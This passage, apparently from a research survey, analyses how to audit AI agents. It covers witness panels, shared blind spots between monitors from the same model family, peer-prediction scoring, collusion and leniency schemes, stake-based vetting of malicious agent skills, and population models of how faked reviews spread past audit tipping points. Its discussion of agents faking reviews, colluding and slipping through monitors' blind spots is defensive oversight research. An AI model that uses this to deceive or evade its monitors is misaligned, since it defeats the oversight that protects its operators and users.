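For questions that need judgement, a witness can at least prove what it examined. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files and answers an outsider's questions about them with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that isolates a program and certifies which code is running. The auditor and the owner of the files both sign a running fingerprint of everything the auditor requests and receives, so neither can later deny what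 the auditor saw. A limit of 40 questions keeps the answers from revealing more than 80 bits of the private data.

Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The signed record can't show that the auditor judged the code correctly, and misleading text in the files could still sway the auditor. But the record would preserve that text, so an investigator could find it later.

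### Blind spots that witnesses share

Four copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same violations. Let r be the probability that a violation falls in a blind spot all the witnesses share, and let q be the chance that one witness spots a violation outside it. Then

d = (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − q)^k)

With r = 0.1 and q = 0.7, detection is 63% with one witness, 82% with two and 89% with four. Adding more witnesses never raises detection above 90%, and an agent that can find the blind spot is never detected.

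Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, take this model from reliability engineering, where it describes backup parts that fail for the same reason, and apply it to an auditor that shares components with the agent it audits, such as the underlying model or the software that connects it to its tools. An input that deceives an agent tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If shared components cause more than 1% of faults to escape every same-family reviewer, adding one independent reviewer is better than adding any number of reviewers from the same family.

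There is some evidence on how much AI reviewers overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

If nine judges provide as much information as two independent votes, the correlation between the judges is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would provide only as much information as about 2.3 independent votes.

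If each judge misses 10% of faults, this correlation could come from a shared blind spot covering up to 4.6% of faults. It could also arise without a blind spot, because some faults may be harder than others for every judge. The two explanations give the same results for pairs of judges, but with nine judges, 4.6% of faults would escape under the first and 0.9% under the second. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three to tell them apart. The judges in the original finding rated text, and the overlap may differ when judges audit agents.

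Combining different methods can catch more violations. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of screening *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load to gain new abilities. They used 779 malicious skills and 300 harmless ones. The best single method missed 5.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly rejected none of the harmless ones. A vote that approved a skill only if at least four of the six methods judged it safe missed 1.5% of the malicious skills but wrongly rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones. The vote therefore caught about 33 more malicious skills than the best single method, but also rejected about 14 harmless ones. These figures may somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers used automated scanners to help label the skills.

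### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading AI audits from 0 to 3 on three separate questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the agent? | What evidence does it use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
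| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned components, and a separate route to the data | Records made inside secure hardware |

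The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an attacker needs to defeat only one. A regulator's auditor that runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account gets a 0. If a provider won't disclose which model it uses, the auditor scores at most 1 on the second question.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model to calculate what share of missed faults, of four kinds, different auditors would find. An internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs would find 5.9% of the missed faults of two kinds and none of the other two. If the team stays where it is in the organisation but switches to different models, fixed-rule checks and secure records, it would find at least 51.6% of every kind. An outside firm that has tamper-evident records but uses the agent's model family would find as little as 8.9%.

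These results suggest that changing the auditor's model can matter more than bringing in an outsider. But they depend on numbers the researchers chose, such as assuming that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses are common misses and that an internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds. Varying those two assumptions moves the 5.9% figure to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The overall grade can also mislead, because the internal team with different models gets a 1 but does better in these results than an audit with a 2 on every question.

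Highly graded evidence can still be incomplete. If a program downloads only the first part of a file and signs it, the signature is genuine but doesn't cover the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to list what it covers and leaves out.

### Getting witnesses to do the work

Suppose a real check uses 1 unit of a witness's computing budget, and the company pays a flat fee for each check. If deterrence works and no agent cheats, a witness that approves every report without looking is never wrong and saves 1 unit each time. But if all the witnesses do this, d falls to zero and agents start cheating again. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*. It is the inspection game with the witness in the company's place.

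Adding witnesses can weaken each one's incentive to check reports if the company penalises them only when a false report gets past the whole panel. When a lone witness with q = 0.7 checks a false report, its check changes the outcome 70% of the time. On a panel of four diligent witnesses, each witness's check matters only when the other three miss the report, so it changes the outcome 1.9% of the time (0.7 × 0.3³). This makes its incentive to check 37 times weaker. The company should therefore reward each witness for its own results.

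One remedy is to plant violations. The company mixes some false reports of its own in with the real ones and pays a bounty to each witness that catches one. If a share s of the reports are plants, checking pays when

s × q × bounty ≥ cost of a check

With a bounty of 50, q = 0.7 and a cost of 1, at least 2.9% of the reports must be plants. The witnesses then have a reason to check even when every real agent is honest. A careless auditor that only meets its quota will miss the plants and earn fewer bounties.

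A witness could also collect every bounty by flagging every report. The company can prevent this by requiring checkable evidence or by charging witnesses for false flags. For similar reasons, Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their false-flag rate alongside their detection rate.

Planted reports work only if witnesses can't tell them from real ones. Otherwise, a witness will check the planted reports and skip the rest. Planted reports also reward witnesses only for catching the kinds of violation that the company thought to plant, so any blind spot the company shares with its witnesses will remain.

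### Scoring one witness against another

Planting a violation requires knowing the right answer. *Peer prediction* is meant for cases where nobody knows it, and pays a witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's report. This differs from paying witnesses to agree, because a witness that sees something unusual can still earn more by reporting it.

Bergemann and colleagues give a two-agent example that is easy to adapt to witnesses. Suppose two witnesses inspect a company's software release, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, both see a pass. If it is bad, one witness, chosen at random, sees a failure and the other sees a pass. The company wants both witnesses to approve good releases and reject bad ones, but each witness prefers to approve every release.

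The method starts with what each witness should believe the other saw. A witness that saw a failure knows that the other saw a pass. A witness that saw a pass should put the chance that the other also saw a pass at two-thirds, because both see a pass half the time, and the first sees a pass while the other sees a failure a quarter of the time.

The company asks both witnesses what they saw and turns each answer into a forecast of the other's answer. "Failure" becomes a forecast that the other will certainly report a pass. "Pass" becomes a forecast of two-thirds pass and one-third failure. The company scores each forecast with a standard rule:

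score = 2 × (probability given to what the other reported) − (sum of the squared probabilities in the forecast)

This gives the following scores:

| | Other reports a pass | Other reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Witness reports a pass | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Witness reports a failure | 1 | −1 |

If the other witness is honest, a witness raises its average score by 2/9 by telling the truth, whether it saw a pass or a failure. A witness that saw a pass scores 5/9 on average by reporting it and 1/3 by lying. A witness that saw a failure scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 on average by lying.

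The company must still get the witnesses to act on the answers. It tells each witness to approve if both reported a pass, and to reject otherwise. When a witness approves as instructed, the company deducts exactly what the approval is worth to that witness, so the witness gains nothing by approving. Disobeying an instruction brings an unlimited penalty. Honest reports and obedience then form an equilibrium in which the witnesses approve exactly the good releases, although the company never learns directly which releases are good.

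Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of agents and any outcome that the agents are able to carry out. The proof multiplies the scores by a factor large enough to outweigh whatever an agent might gain by lying:

factor ≥ (largest possible gain from a lie) / (smallest gap between two types' forecasts)

The gap is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. In the example it is 2/9, so a possible gain of 10 would require a factor of 45. If the forecasts differed by only one percentage point, the factor would have to be 50,000.

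The proof therefore requires rewards to be free and unlimited, as they are in training. A company that rewards working witnesses with money or computing budget can't multiply those rewards by 50,000. The proof also requires agents with different information or goals to hold different beliefs about the other agents. If an honest witness and a corrupt one see the same failure and expect the same report from their partner, their forecasts are identical and no score can distinguish them.

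The designer must also know what each kind of agent believes. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and point to work by Qiu and colleagues that relaxes this last requirement. In that work, an expert model estimates how one participant's answer predicts another's. Qiu and colleagues used the resulting scores to retrain a model that had been trained to deceive, and the retraining recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost.

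### When witnesses coordinate

One objection to peer prediction is that witnesses can settle on reports that reveal nothing. In the release example, suppose one witness reports a failure and the other reports a pass, whatever they see. The first scores 1 and would drop to 7/9 by switching to a pass. The second scores 1/9 and would drop to −1 by switching to a failure. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and in it the company rejects every release.

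A defender of peer prediction can reply that honest witnesses in this example score higher, averaging 2/3 each, while the uninformative pair averages 5/9. If witnesses tend to settle on whatever gives them the highest score as a group, they should prefer honesty.

But colluding witnesses can do better still by both always reporting a pass, which gives each a score of 7/9 and lets every release through. This isn't an equilibrium, because either witness could raise its own score to 1 by switching to always reporting a failure. That incentive should break up collusion between independent witnesses, but two copies of one model with the same prompt may both resist it, since they tend to respond alike.

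Occasional checks by the company can make up for this. In the example, lying in this way gains each witness 1/9 per release on average (7/9 − 2/3), and each witness sees a failure on a quarter of releases. If a witness loses 10 when a check exposes the lie, the company needs to check just over 4.4% of releases. Peer prediction lets the company check less often, but it still has to check. Pairing witnesses at random, keeping the pairs secret and using different models would also make coordination harder.

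Another option is to reward witnesses for informing on one another. Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. In a European case against truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, suggest that AI platforms do the same, with smaller benefits for agents that confess later. They also suggest adding dedicated whistleblower agents, so that a platform doesn't have to rely on colluders to report each other.

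In the review case, immunity alone works only if the agents distrust each other enough. Suppose a reviewer and its checker pass each other's empty reports. Each gains 10 if they get away with it and loses 90 if an outside audit exposes them, which happens 5% of the time. If both stay silent, each gains 5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90). Confessing with immunity is worth 0, so an agent that trusts its partner stays silent. Confessing becomes the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than about a 5.3% chance that its partner will confess first and leave it with the full penalty. To break up more trusting partnerships, a platform has to offer a bounty of more than 5 on top of immunity.

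These proposals haven't been tested the way human leniency programmes have. Idowu and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell which agent was responsible for coordinated behaviour, and that a developer can slightly modify a penalised agent and release it as a new one. A bounty for confessions also gives agents a reason to invent them, so here too the platform needs evidence it can check.

Bergemann and colleagues propose a different method for agents with opposite biases. Suppose one agent wants every estimate to be 1 too high and another wants it to be 1 too low. The company knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which. It rewards each agent using a formula that uses the difference between their two estimates to calculate the biases and cancel them. The company can make the remaining errors as small as it likes. At one setting, each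 estimate is 0.1 away from the truth instead of 1.

Unlike the peer-prediction example, this scheme has only one equilibrium, so the agents can't settle on a bad one. But it works only because the company knows exactly how one agent's bias relates to the other's. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when the company doesn't know this.

They also consider a weak witness that can't judge an agent's work but can tell how biased the agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The witness may be biased too. The company asks the witness to choose the agent's reward scheme from a menu, which has one scheme for each degree of bias. Choosing the wrong scheme would move some of the agent's choices in the direction the witness prefers but push others to an extreme that the witness likes even less, so it does best to choose the right one. The company only needs to know an upper limit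 on the witness's bias, not its exact size.

### An audit committee with money at stake

Shen and colleagues combine several of these ideas in SIGIL, a system that vets skills before agents can load them. At least five auditors examine each skill, put down a deposit, and vote on whether the skill is safe. SIGIL weights their votes by reputation and approves the skill if at least 60% of the weighted vote is in favor. Auditors that vote with the consensus earn a fee, and those that vote against it lose twice the standard fee from their deposits.

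If someone later shows that an approved skill is malicious, the auditors that approved it lose money. The person who exposed the skill gets 30% of that money, the auditors that voted against it share 40%, and the system keeps the rest. Dissenters may still lose money overall. If three of five auditors approve a malicious skill, the other two each lose a full penalty at first and later recover only 60% of it, although they also gain reputation.

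Shen and colleagues analyse one round of voting as a game between a developer, who may submit a malicious skill and offer a bribe, and one auditor. An honest vote earns the auditor the fee, while a dishonest one brings a penalty larger than any bribe a rational developer would pay. They conclude that the only equilibrium is for the developer to submit a harmless skill and the auditor to vote honestly. But their analysis assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. If those auditors approved every skill without reading it, the consensus would always be "safe", and an auditor that correctly voted against a malicious skill would lose money unless a later investigation corrected the consensus.

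The game also leaves out the cost of auditing. Suppose 1% of skills are malicious, the other auditors are honest, and one auditor approves everything unread. One time in 100, it loses the fee it would have earned and pays a penalty of twice that amount, for an average loss of 3% of the fee per skill. If a real audit costs more than that, the auditor does better by not looking, before counting damage to its reputation. Planting enough malicious skills to bring the share to 10% would raise the break-even cost to 30% of the fee.

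The researchers also simulated 600 rounds of voting with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, drawing five auditors for each round. Every auditor started with 100 credits, gained 0.56 for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for an incorrect one. They compared four kinds of auditor:

| Auditor | Credits after 600 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 189 |
| Honest 80% of the time | 148 |
| Malicious half the time | 35 |
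| Correct only 30% of the time | 0 |

Most of this follows from the payoffs. A wrong vote costs twice what a correct one earns, so any auditor that is right more than two-thirds of the time makes money. The simulation therefore shows that frequent dishonest votes are expensive, but it doesn't show that auditors have to read the skills to make a profit. If 95% of skills were harmless, an auditor that approved everything unread would be right 95% of the time and earn more than the auditor that is honest 80% of the time.

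In a separate simulation of collusion, Shen and colleagues let 20%, 30% or 40% of 20 auditors coordinate their votes. In each case, the committee's accuracy improved over 100 rounds as the colluders lost reputation. This improvement relies on honest auditors holding most of the reputation, which is harder to guarantee early on in a small panel. If five of the 20 auditors are malicious and all 20 have equal reputations, a random panel of five has a malicious majority about 7% of the time.

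### Team size and the supervisor's incentives

A company could make its teams easier to monitor instead of adding witnesses. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a company that sees only a noisy measure of a team's total output and pays each agent a bonus based on it. The output of larger teams is harder to measure. If the measure gets noisier and the team size is fixed, the company should reduce the bonus, because the agents dislike pay that depends on luck. If the company can also change the team size, it should shrink the team and reduce the bonus by less.

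If the variance of the noise grows as a fixed power of the number of agents, the best bonus doesn't change as the measure gets noisier. For example, if the variance grows with the square of team size, the best bonus is always half the value of the output. When the measure becomes four times as noisy, the company should halve the team and leave the bonus alone. Ray's model is about how hard agents work, so it applies only indirectly to agents that break rules. Still, it suggests that a company that can no longer monitor a large team well should consider splitting it up before changing the agents' rewards.

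Ray also adds a supervisor that can pay to make the measure more accurate, and whose own pay depends on the team's output. Monitoring makes the supervisor's pay steadier but no higher on average, so the supervisor monitors only if it dislikes risk. Ray argues that AI agents may dislike risk too, for instance because a run of low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and force it to shut down. A company that isn't sure whether its supervisor dislikes risk would do better to pay it for the violations it finds, including planted ones.

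## Modelling how deviation spreads through a population

Whether an agent benefits from faking a review can depend on what other agents do. Agents copy methods that earn credit, so a trick that one agent finds can soon spread to the rest. The company also audits all the agents from one budget, so each agent that deviates makes the company less likely to audit the next.

Deviation can spread without agents talking to each other. A user may copy the prompt of a colleague's more successful agent, and a developer may keep the settings that earn the most credit and drop the rest. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model rewrote the agents' prompts and market results determined which prompts survived. The prompts evolved towards undesirable behaviour, although nobody had set an objective and the agents did not know they were under selection.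 *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift in a bidding game, where competition made agents more deceptive and honest strategies lost out. That game largely leaves out long-term reputation, which might have helped the honest agents. Still, both results suggest that a population can pass a test at launch and become dishonest later.

### Copying what pays

The usual model of this process is the *replicator equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, derive it for people who may break a law. In their model, people occasionally compare payoffs with someone chosen at random. If the other person follows a different strategy and did better, the first may switch to it, without needing to know the audit rate or the penalty. The probability of switching is proportional to the difference in payoff.

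Write x for the share of agents that deviate and b for how readily agents copy. In the terms used so far, the equation is

rate of change of x = b × x × (1 − x) × [g − pd × (g + F)]

The term x × (1 − x) reflects how often a deviator and an honest agent meet. The term in square brackets is the average value of a deviation, so the deterrence condition also determines whether deviation spreads or dies out.

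In the review case, with a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and a detection probability of 80%, a deviation is worth 2 on average at an audit rate of 10%. If an agent that sees a payoff advantage of 2 switches 10% of the time, and 10 of the 1,000 agents deviate at first, half the population will be deviating after about 46 rounds. At an audit rate of 12%, the advantage is only 0.4 and reaching half takes about 230 rounds. At that rate, the company would see only about 20 deviators after 35 rounds and might conclude that its audits were working.

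If x is zero, it stays at zero even without audits, because there is no deviating agent to copy. A population can therefore look honest simply because no agent has yet found a way to cheat.

A company that audits more as violations rise can stop the spread partway. If it sets the audit rate at twice the share of false reports, deviation settles at 6.25% and the audit rate at 12.5%. Kolokoltsov and colleagues prove that a mixed state of this kind is stable when the inspector responds at once to the current violation rate and can afford to inspect as much as it wants, but few companies have an audit budget that flexible.

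### When audits run short

Now suppose the company can afford only 50 audits a round for its 1,000 agents. Random audits would cover 5% of reports, well short of the 12.5% it needs. But it has a program that flags suspicious reports, and for now assume that the program flags every false report and no honest ones. The company aims all 50 audits at flagged agents, so the chance of an audit depends on how many agents deviate:

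| Agents deviating | Chance that the company audits a given deviator | Average value of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | −70 |
| 200 | 25% | −10 |
| 400 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 500 | 10% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6 |

Deterrence holds while at most 400 agents deviate (50 / 0.125 = 400). If 390 agents deviate, honest agents do slightly better and deviation shrinks, but if 410 do, deviation spreads until nearly everyone deviates. The population therefore has two stable states, with a tipping point at 400 deviating agents.

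Flagging lets the company keep an honest population honest with 50 audits instead of 125. The risk is that the company can't see how close the population is to the tipping point. If it cut its budget from 125 audits to 50 while nobody was deviating, nothing would change. Then a faulty update might lead 450 agents to deviate at once. Reversing the trend would take 57 audits a round if the company reacted immediately, but about 125 if it waited until almost everyone was deviating.

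Social norms can produce the same kind of trap. Kolokoltsov and colleagues include people's discomfort at breaking the law, which fades as lawbreaking becomes common. In their model, an authority can cut fines for a long time with little effect until crime suddenly jumps, and restoring the old fine does not bring crime back down. AI agents probably don't feel this discomfort, but an agent that follows the behaviour it sees in other agents' logs could act similarly.

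A company on the wrong side of the tipping point may be able to recover without a larger budget. The crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman proposed *dynamic concentration*, which *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes as warning potential violators and then punishing a few severely. In the review case, the company could announce that 300 named agents now have priority for all 50 audits. Each of them faces an audit rate of at least 16.7% and does better by complying. Once they comply, they use up no audits, and the company can extend the threat to the next 300. This works only if the agents believe the announcement. Agents that merely copy others will respond more slowly, and only if some honest agents remain to copy.

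### More flags without more reviewers

A better flagging program may not deter more deviation if the company can't audit every agent it flags. Suppose 500 agents deviate and the program flags half of them at random. The company has 250 flags but can audit only 50 agents, so it audits 10% of the deviators. If it upgrades to a program that flags all 500, it still audits only 50, so the chance of being audited stays at 10% and the upgrade adds no deterrence.

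Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, reach a related result with a different model, which has one regulator and one firm. When the regulator detects and penalises a violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. There are three possible equilibria: the firm complies, it violates until the regulator recognises the violation, or it keeps redesigning. AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping once recognised, but only if the regulator's investment exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, more monitoring can create more work without reducing total harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises.

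Their congestion comes from one firm returning with new versions, while in the review case it comes from many agents deviating at once. The two effects can combine. If agents change their methods so often that confirming each violation takes two audits, 50 audits can confirm only 25 violations, and the tipping point falls from 400 agents to 200.

Jin and colleagues also find that when scarce human reviewers have to check what the AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations. In the review case, if the program also flags 5% of honest agents, those agents take up some of the audits and the tipping point falls to about 368 deviators. At 20%, it falls to 250. At 40%, an honest population already produces 400 flags, so deterrence fails as soon as anyone deviates.

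Population growth has a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, while the load on reviewers can compound. With 50 audits and a perfect flagging program, the tipping point stays at 400 agents whatever the population size, so it falls from 40% of a population of 1,000 to 5% of a population of 8,000.

### Rewarding the auditors

In the models so far, auditors have done what the company wanted. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a population in which auditors also copy strategies that earn more. It has 50 auditors, 50 companies racing to develop AI systems, and a government that sets the auditors' rewards. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 less than a low-quality auditor, which catches nobody. Each company sees its auditor's quality before deciding how to behave, but the government can't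 tell the two types apart. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a high-quality auditor.

Skipping safety work speeds up development but risks a disaster. In the main case, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk. Leaving aside the cost of safety measures, two unsafe companies produce only 60% as much value as two safe ones (0.4 × 1.5). However, an unsafe company usually reaches the market before a safe rival, so companies skip safety although society would prefer that they didn't. Bova et al. call the range of cases where this happens the *dilemma zone*. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of safe development.

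In the model used by Bova et al., auditors and companies learn by imitation. A randomly chosen player compares itself with a peer and copies it with a probability that rises with the peer's payoff advantage. Players try new strategies so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before anyone tries another. The model therefore moves between six states, in each of which all the auditors behave alike and all the companies behave alike. Bova et al. calculate how much time it spends in each state.

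The first of two reward schemes pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. High-quality auditing costs 1 and makes companies behave safely, so high-quality auditors have nobody to catch and earn −1, while low-quality ones earn 0. The auditors then lower their quality, and the companies become unsafe again. Even if every company were unsafe, the bounty would bring in only 0.72 on average, less than the cost of high-quality auditing. A larger bounty would not fix the problem, because once companies are safe whenever their auditor is high-quality, such an auditor never collects it.

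The second scheme pays every auditor 1.2 per company in advance and takes the money back if the government later discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. When companies adjust to their auditors, a high-quality auditor now earns 0.2 and a low-quality one earns 0. High-quality auditors become common in the dilemma zone, and unsafe behaviour falls but doesn't disappear. If companies drift into being safe regardless of their auditors, a low-quality auditor keeps the whole 1.2, so audit quality falls again and some companies return to being unsafe.

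This scheme can also cause what Bova et al. call *over-regulation*, where auditors slow down companies whose risk-taking benefits society. In one example, they suppose skipping safety in language models carries a risk of around 50% but makes development about four times as fast. Unsafe companies then produce twice as much value as safe ones (0.5 × 4), and auditing mostly does harm. Raising the payment to auditors makes this worse, because more of them stay high-quality even though their audits are harmful in this case.

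A government that does all the auditing itself, with the same 60% detection rate, eliminates unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but over-regulates far more. The government never gives up, whereas private auditors tend to give up where they cannot deter companies, since they would have to return too many payments.

In that illustration, the case against auditing language models depends on a disaster harming only the company that caused it. When Bova et al. add harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing does much better and over-regulation matters less.

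The warning about bounties seems more useful to the software company than the welfare estimates, and it strengthens the case for planting violations. The company might also keep the quality of its witnesses secret, because companies in the model know which auditors are good and can limit their safe behaviour to those auditors.

### When a few models advise many agents

A company may run 1,000 agents on only two or three models. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, argue that the players in such a population are the models. In their theory, each model, or its provider, gives instructions that its many clients follow, and the model aims to maximise its clients' total payoff.

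They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two clients meet and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. If clients chose for themselves, each would do better by defecting, whatever the other did, so all of them would defect and get −4.

Suppose one model advises 90% of the clients and another advises 10%. The large model's clients mostly meet each other, so advising them to defect would mostly make them hurt one another. The large model does best by advising them all to cooperate, which gives them an average payoff of −2.3 (0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × −5). The small model advises its clients to defect, and they average −0.4, mainly by exploiting the large model's clients. In other games the larger model does better, so neither size has a general advantage.

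Cooperation between clients can be bad for the designer. In the earlier example, a reviewer and a checker each gain 5 on average by passing each other's empty reports. A bounty of just over 5, on top of immunity, can get one of them to confess. But if the same model advises both and adds their payoffs together, silence is worth 10 to it. When one client confesses, it receives the bounty and the other loses 90, so the bounty has to exceed 100 for the model to prefer confession.

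Shaki and colleagues prove that in a single round, shared advice changes the possible equilibria only if some model advises more than one role in the same interaction. This is another reason, besides shared blind spots, to run reviewers and checkers on different models. Using different models offers less protection when the same models interact repeatedly. If they give enough weight to future payoffs, two separate models can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone, which can include collusion.

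A model that advises many agents can also push a population past its tipping point. With 50 audits aimed at flagged agents, an agent that deviates alone loses 70 on average, so the mechanism is incentive compatible. But suppose 600 of the 1,000 agents deviate on the advice of one model. The company audits 50 of them and exposes 40, who lose 90 each, while the other 560 gain 10 each. Together, the model's clients make a net gain of 2,000. If penalties apply only to the agents that audits expose, 50 audits can deter a model that advises up to 400 agents, but not one that advises more.

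### Tracing a deviation to one model

One remedy is to penalise the model as a whole, but the company must first identify the model responsible. This is easy if the company logs which model runs each agent. Shaki and colleagues show that the model can be identified even when nobody can see which model advised which client, as long as everyone knows what share of the clients each model advises.

Suppose model A advises 600 agents, B advises 300 and C advises 100. All the agents are supposed to review software, but A secretly tells 50 of its agents to skip the work. Everyone can see that 50 agents skipped it, but any of the three models could be responsible, because each advises more than 50 agents.

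The models therefore take turns under inspection. The model under inspection picks a few rounds at random, without revealing them to the others in advance, and tells all its agents to skip in those rounds. When C runs such a test, its 100 agents skip. If the total is 150, C cannot be the only source, and the inspection moves on. B's tests account for 300, so a total of 350 clears B. When A's turn comes, the total never exceeds 600, so A is not cleared. Agents also skip in far more rounds than A's tests can explain, and the other models then punish A for a fixed period by instructing their own agents in whatever way hurts A's agents most. A could avoid punishment by deviating only rarely, but then it would gain little.

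A designer who controls the mix of models in each team can estimate each model's rate of false reports more simply, by comparing teams with different mixes. If 8.2% of reports are false in a team of 80% model A and 20% model B, and 2.8% are false in a team with the opposite mix, then 10% of A's reports and 1% of B's are false. This assumes that each model behaves the same way in both teams.

Penalising the whole model can make even sparse audits effective. When the company audits a random 5% of reports, a single agent still gains from a false report. But if the company penalises all 600 of A's agents by 90 each when it exposes one of them, a false report brings the model 10 against a 4% chance of losing 54,000. However, mistaken accusations then do much more harm. If one audit in 1,000 wrongly accuses an honest agent, the company will penalise all 600 agents in about 3% of rounds even when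 all of them are honest.

This threat deters only if the model weighs its clients' payoffs together. If each agent maximises only its own credit, a collective penalty adds nothing to the 90 that an agent already stood to lose, and it punishes 599 others for no benefit. Shaki and colleagues describe their work as forward-looking and acknowledge that developers now mostly train models to help one user at a time. They also assume that clients obey and do not switch providers. Obedience is plausible for software agents, and for people they cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which participants agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. Switching would change a model's incentives, because the model would have to keep its clients as well as earn payoffs for them.

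### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of these results change when the auditors learn too. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who both copy their more successful peers. An inspection costs 1 and catching an offender earns 4, so inspecting is worthwhile when more than 25% of citizens offend. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in an endless cycle, but crime still averages 25% whatever the penalty, as in the inspection game.

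With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group, which ends the cycle. Crime is most likely to survive under moderate penalties. Very heavy penalties usually eliminate it, because the cycle brings the number of offenders close to zero. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also eliminate it, because they tend to leave every inspector inspecting all the time.

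When inspectors are very rare, the outcome depends on how many citizens offend at first. If more than 25% do, all the inspectors start inspecting and crime dies out. If fewer do, all the inspectors stop and eventually everyone offends. This is the opposite of the tipping example, where a low starting level of deviation keeps the population honest. The results differ because the software company keeps running its 50 audits when there is little to catch, while these inspectors stop when catches are rare. The inspectors never resume, because agents in this model can only copy others and nobody is left inspecting for them to copy. An occasional experiment by one inspector would restart the process, so the prediction of permanent collapse is probably too pessimistic.

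In *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies*, violations and enforcement keep fluctuating under fixed penalties but settle under penalties that vary with conditions. A designer who sees repeated bursts of deviation therefore can't tell from the bursts alone whether the penalty is too low, because a fixed penalty could also cause them.

Modellers also have to choose how reliably agents copy success. Bova et al. assume at least a 90% chance of copying a strategy that does better by one standard deviation, and find that auditing works less well when copying is noisier. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who copy each other's AI assistants much less reliably. Under its rule, a user has only a 73% chance of copying an assistant with the largest possible advantage, and users often copy assistants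 that do worse. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to how companies and users replace their agents.

Fixed agents may not follow these models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares an evolutionary model with the choices of five language models. The evolutionary model predicts that larger payoffs favour defection in a finite population with noisy copying. The language models, taken together, became more cooperative as payoffs grew. Both results can hold, because the evolutionary model describes which strategies survive, while the language models' choices show how given agents respond. A designer who wants to predict behaviour next week needs to know how the current agents respond. The evolutionary model is the one to use for predicting behaviour next year, after many rounds of replacement.

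The replicator equation also assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose instead that the 1,000 agents work in 10 separate teams and copy only their teammates. If the company gives each team 5 of the 50 audits, deviation spreads through a team once more than 40 of its agents deviate, even if everyone else is honest. If the company pools the audits, it can send all 50 to that team and restore deterrence there. But if everyone in five teams deviates at once, the 500 deviators are too many for pooled audits to deter anyone, while separate budgets would still protect the other five teams.

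Deviation can also spread without agents copying each other. In the version of the model in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* that best matches how participation grew in the July 2026 incident, the agents do not interact, but they hold different beliefs and react to the same public discoveries. The number of deviators over time could look much the same with or without copying, but the remedies differ. Keeping agents from seeing each other's work would slow copying, but it would do little if every agent could learn of the same weakness from a public source.

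## Setting the audit rate and the number of witnesses together

The audit budget was an input to the population models. A company has to decide how large to make that budget and how to divide it, because frequent audits by one witness can deter the same violation as rarer audits by several.

### The cheapest mix

Each audit has a fixed cost, A, such as rebuilding the files an agent worked on, and a further cost, w, for each witness. If the company audits a share p of actions with k witnesses each, it pays

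cost per action = p × (A + k × w)

It wants this to be as low as possible while still meeting the deterrence condition

p × d(k) ≥ g / (g + F)
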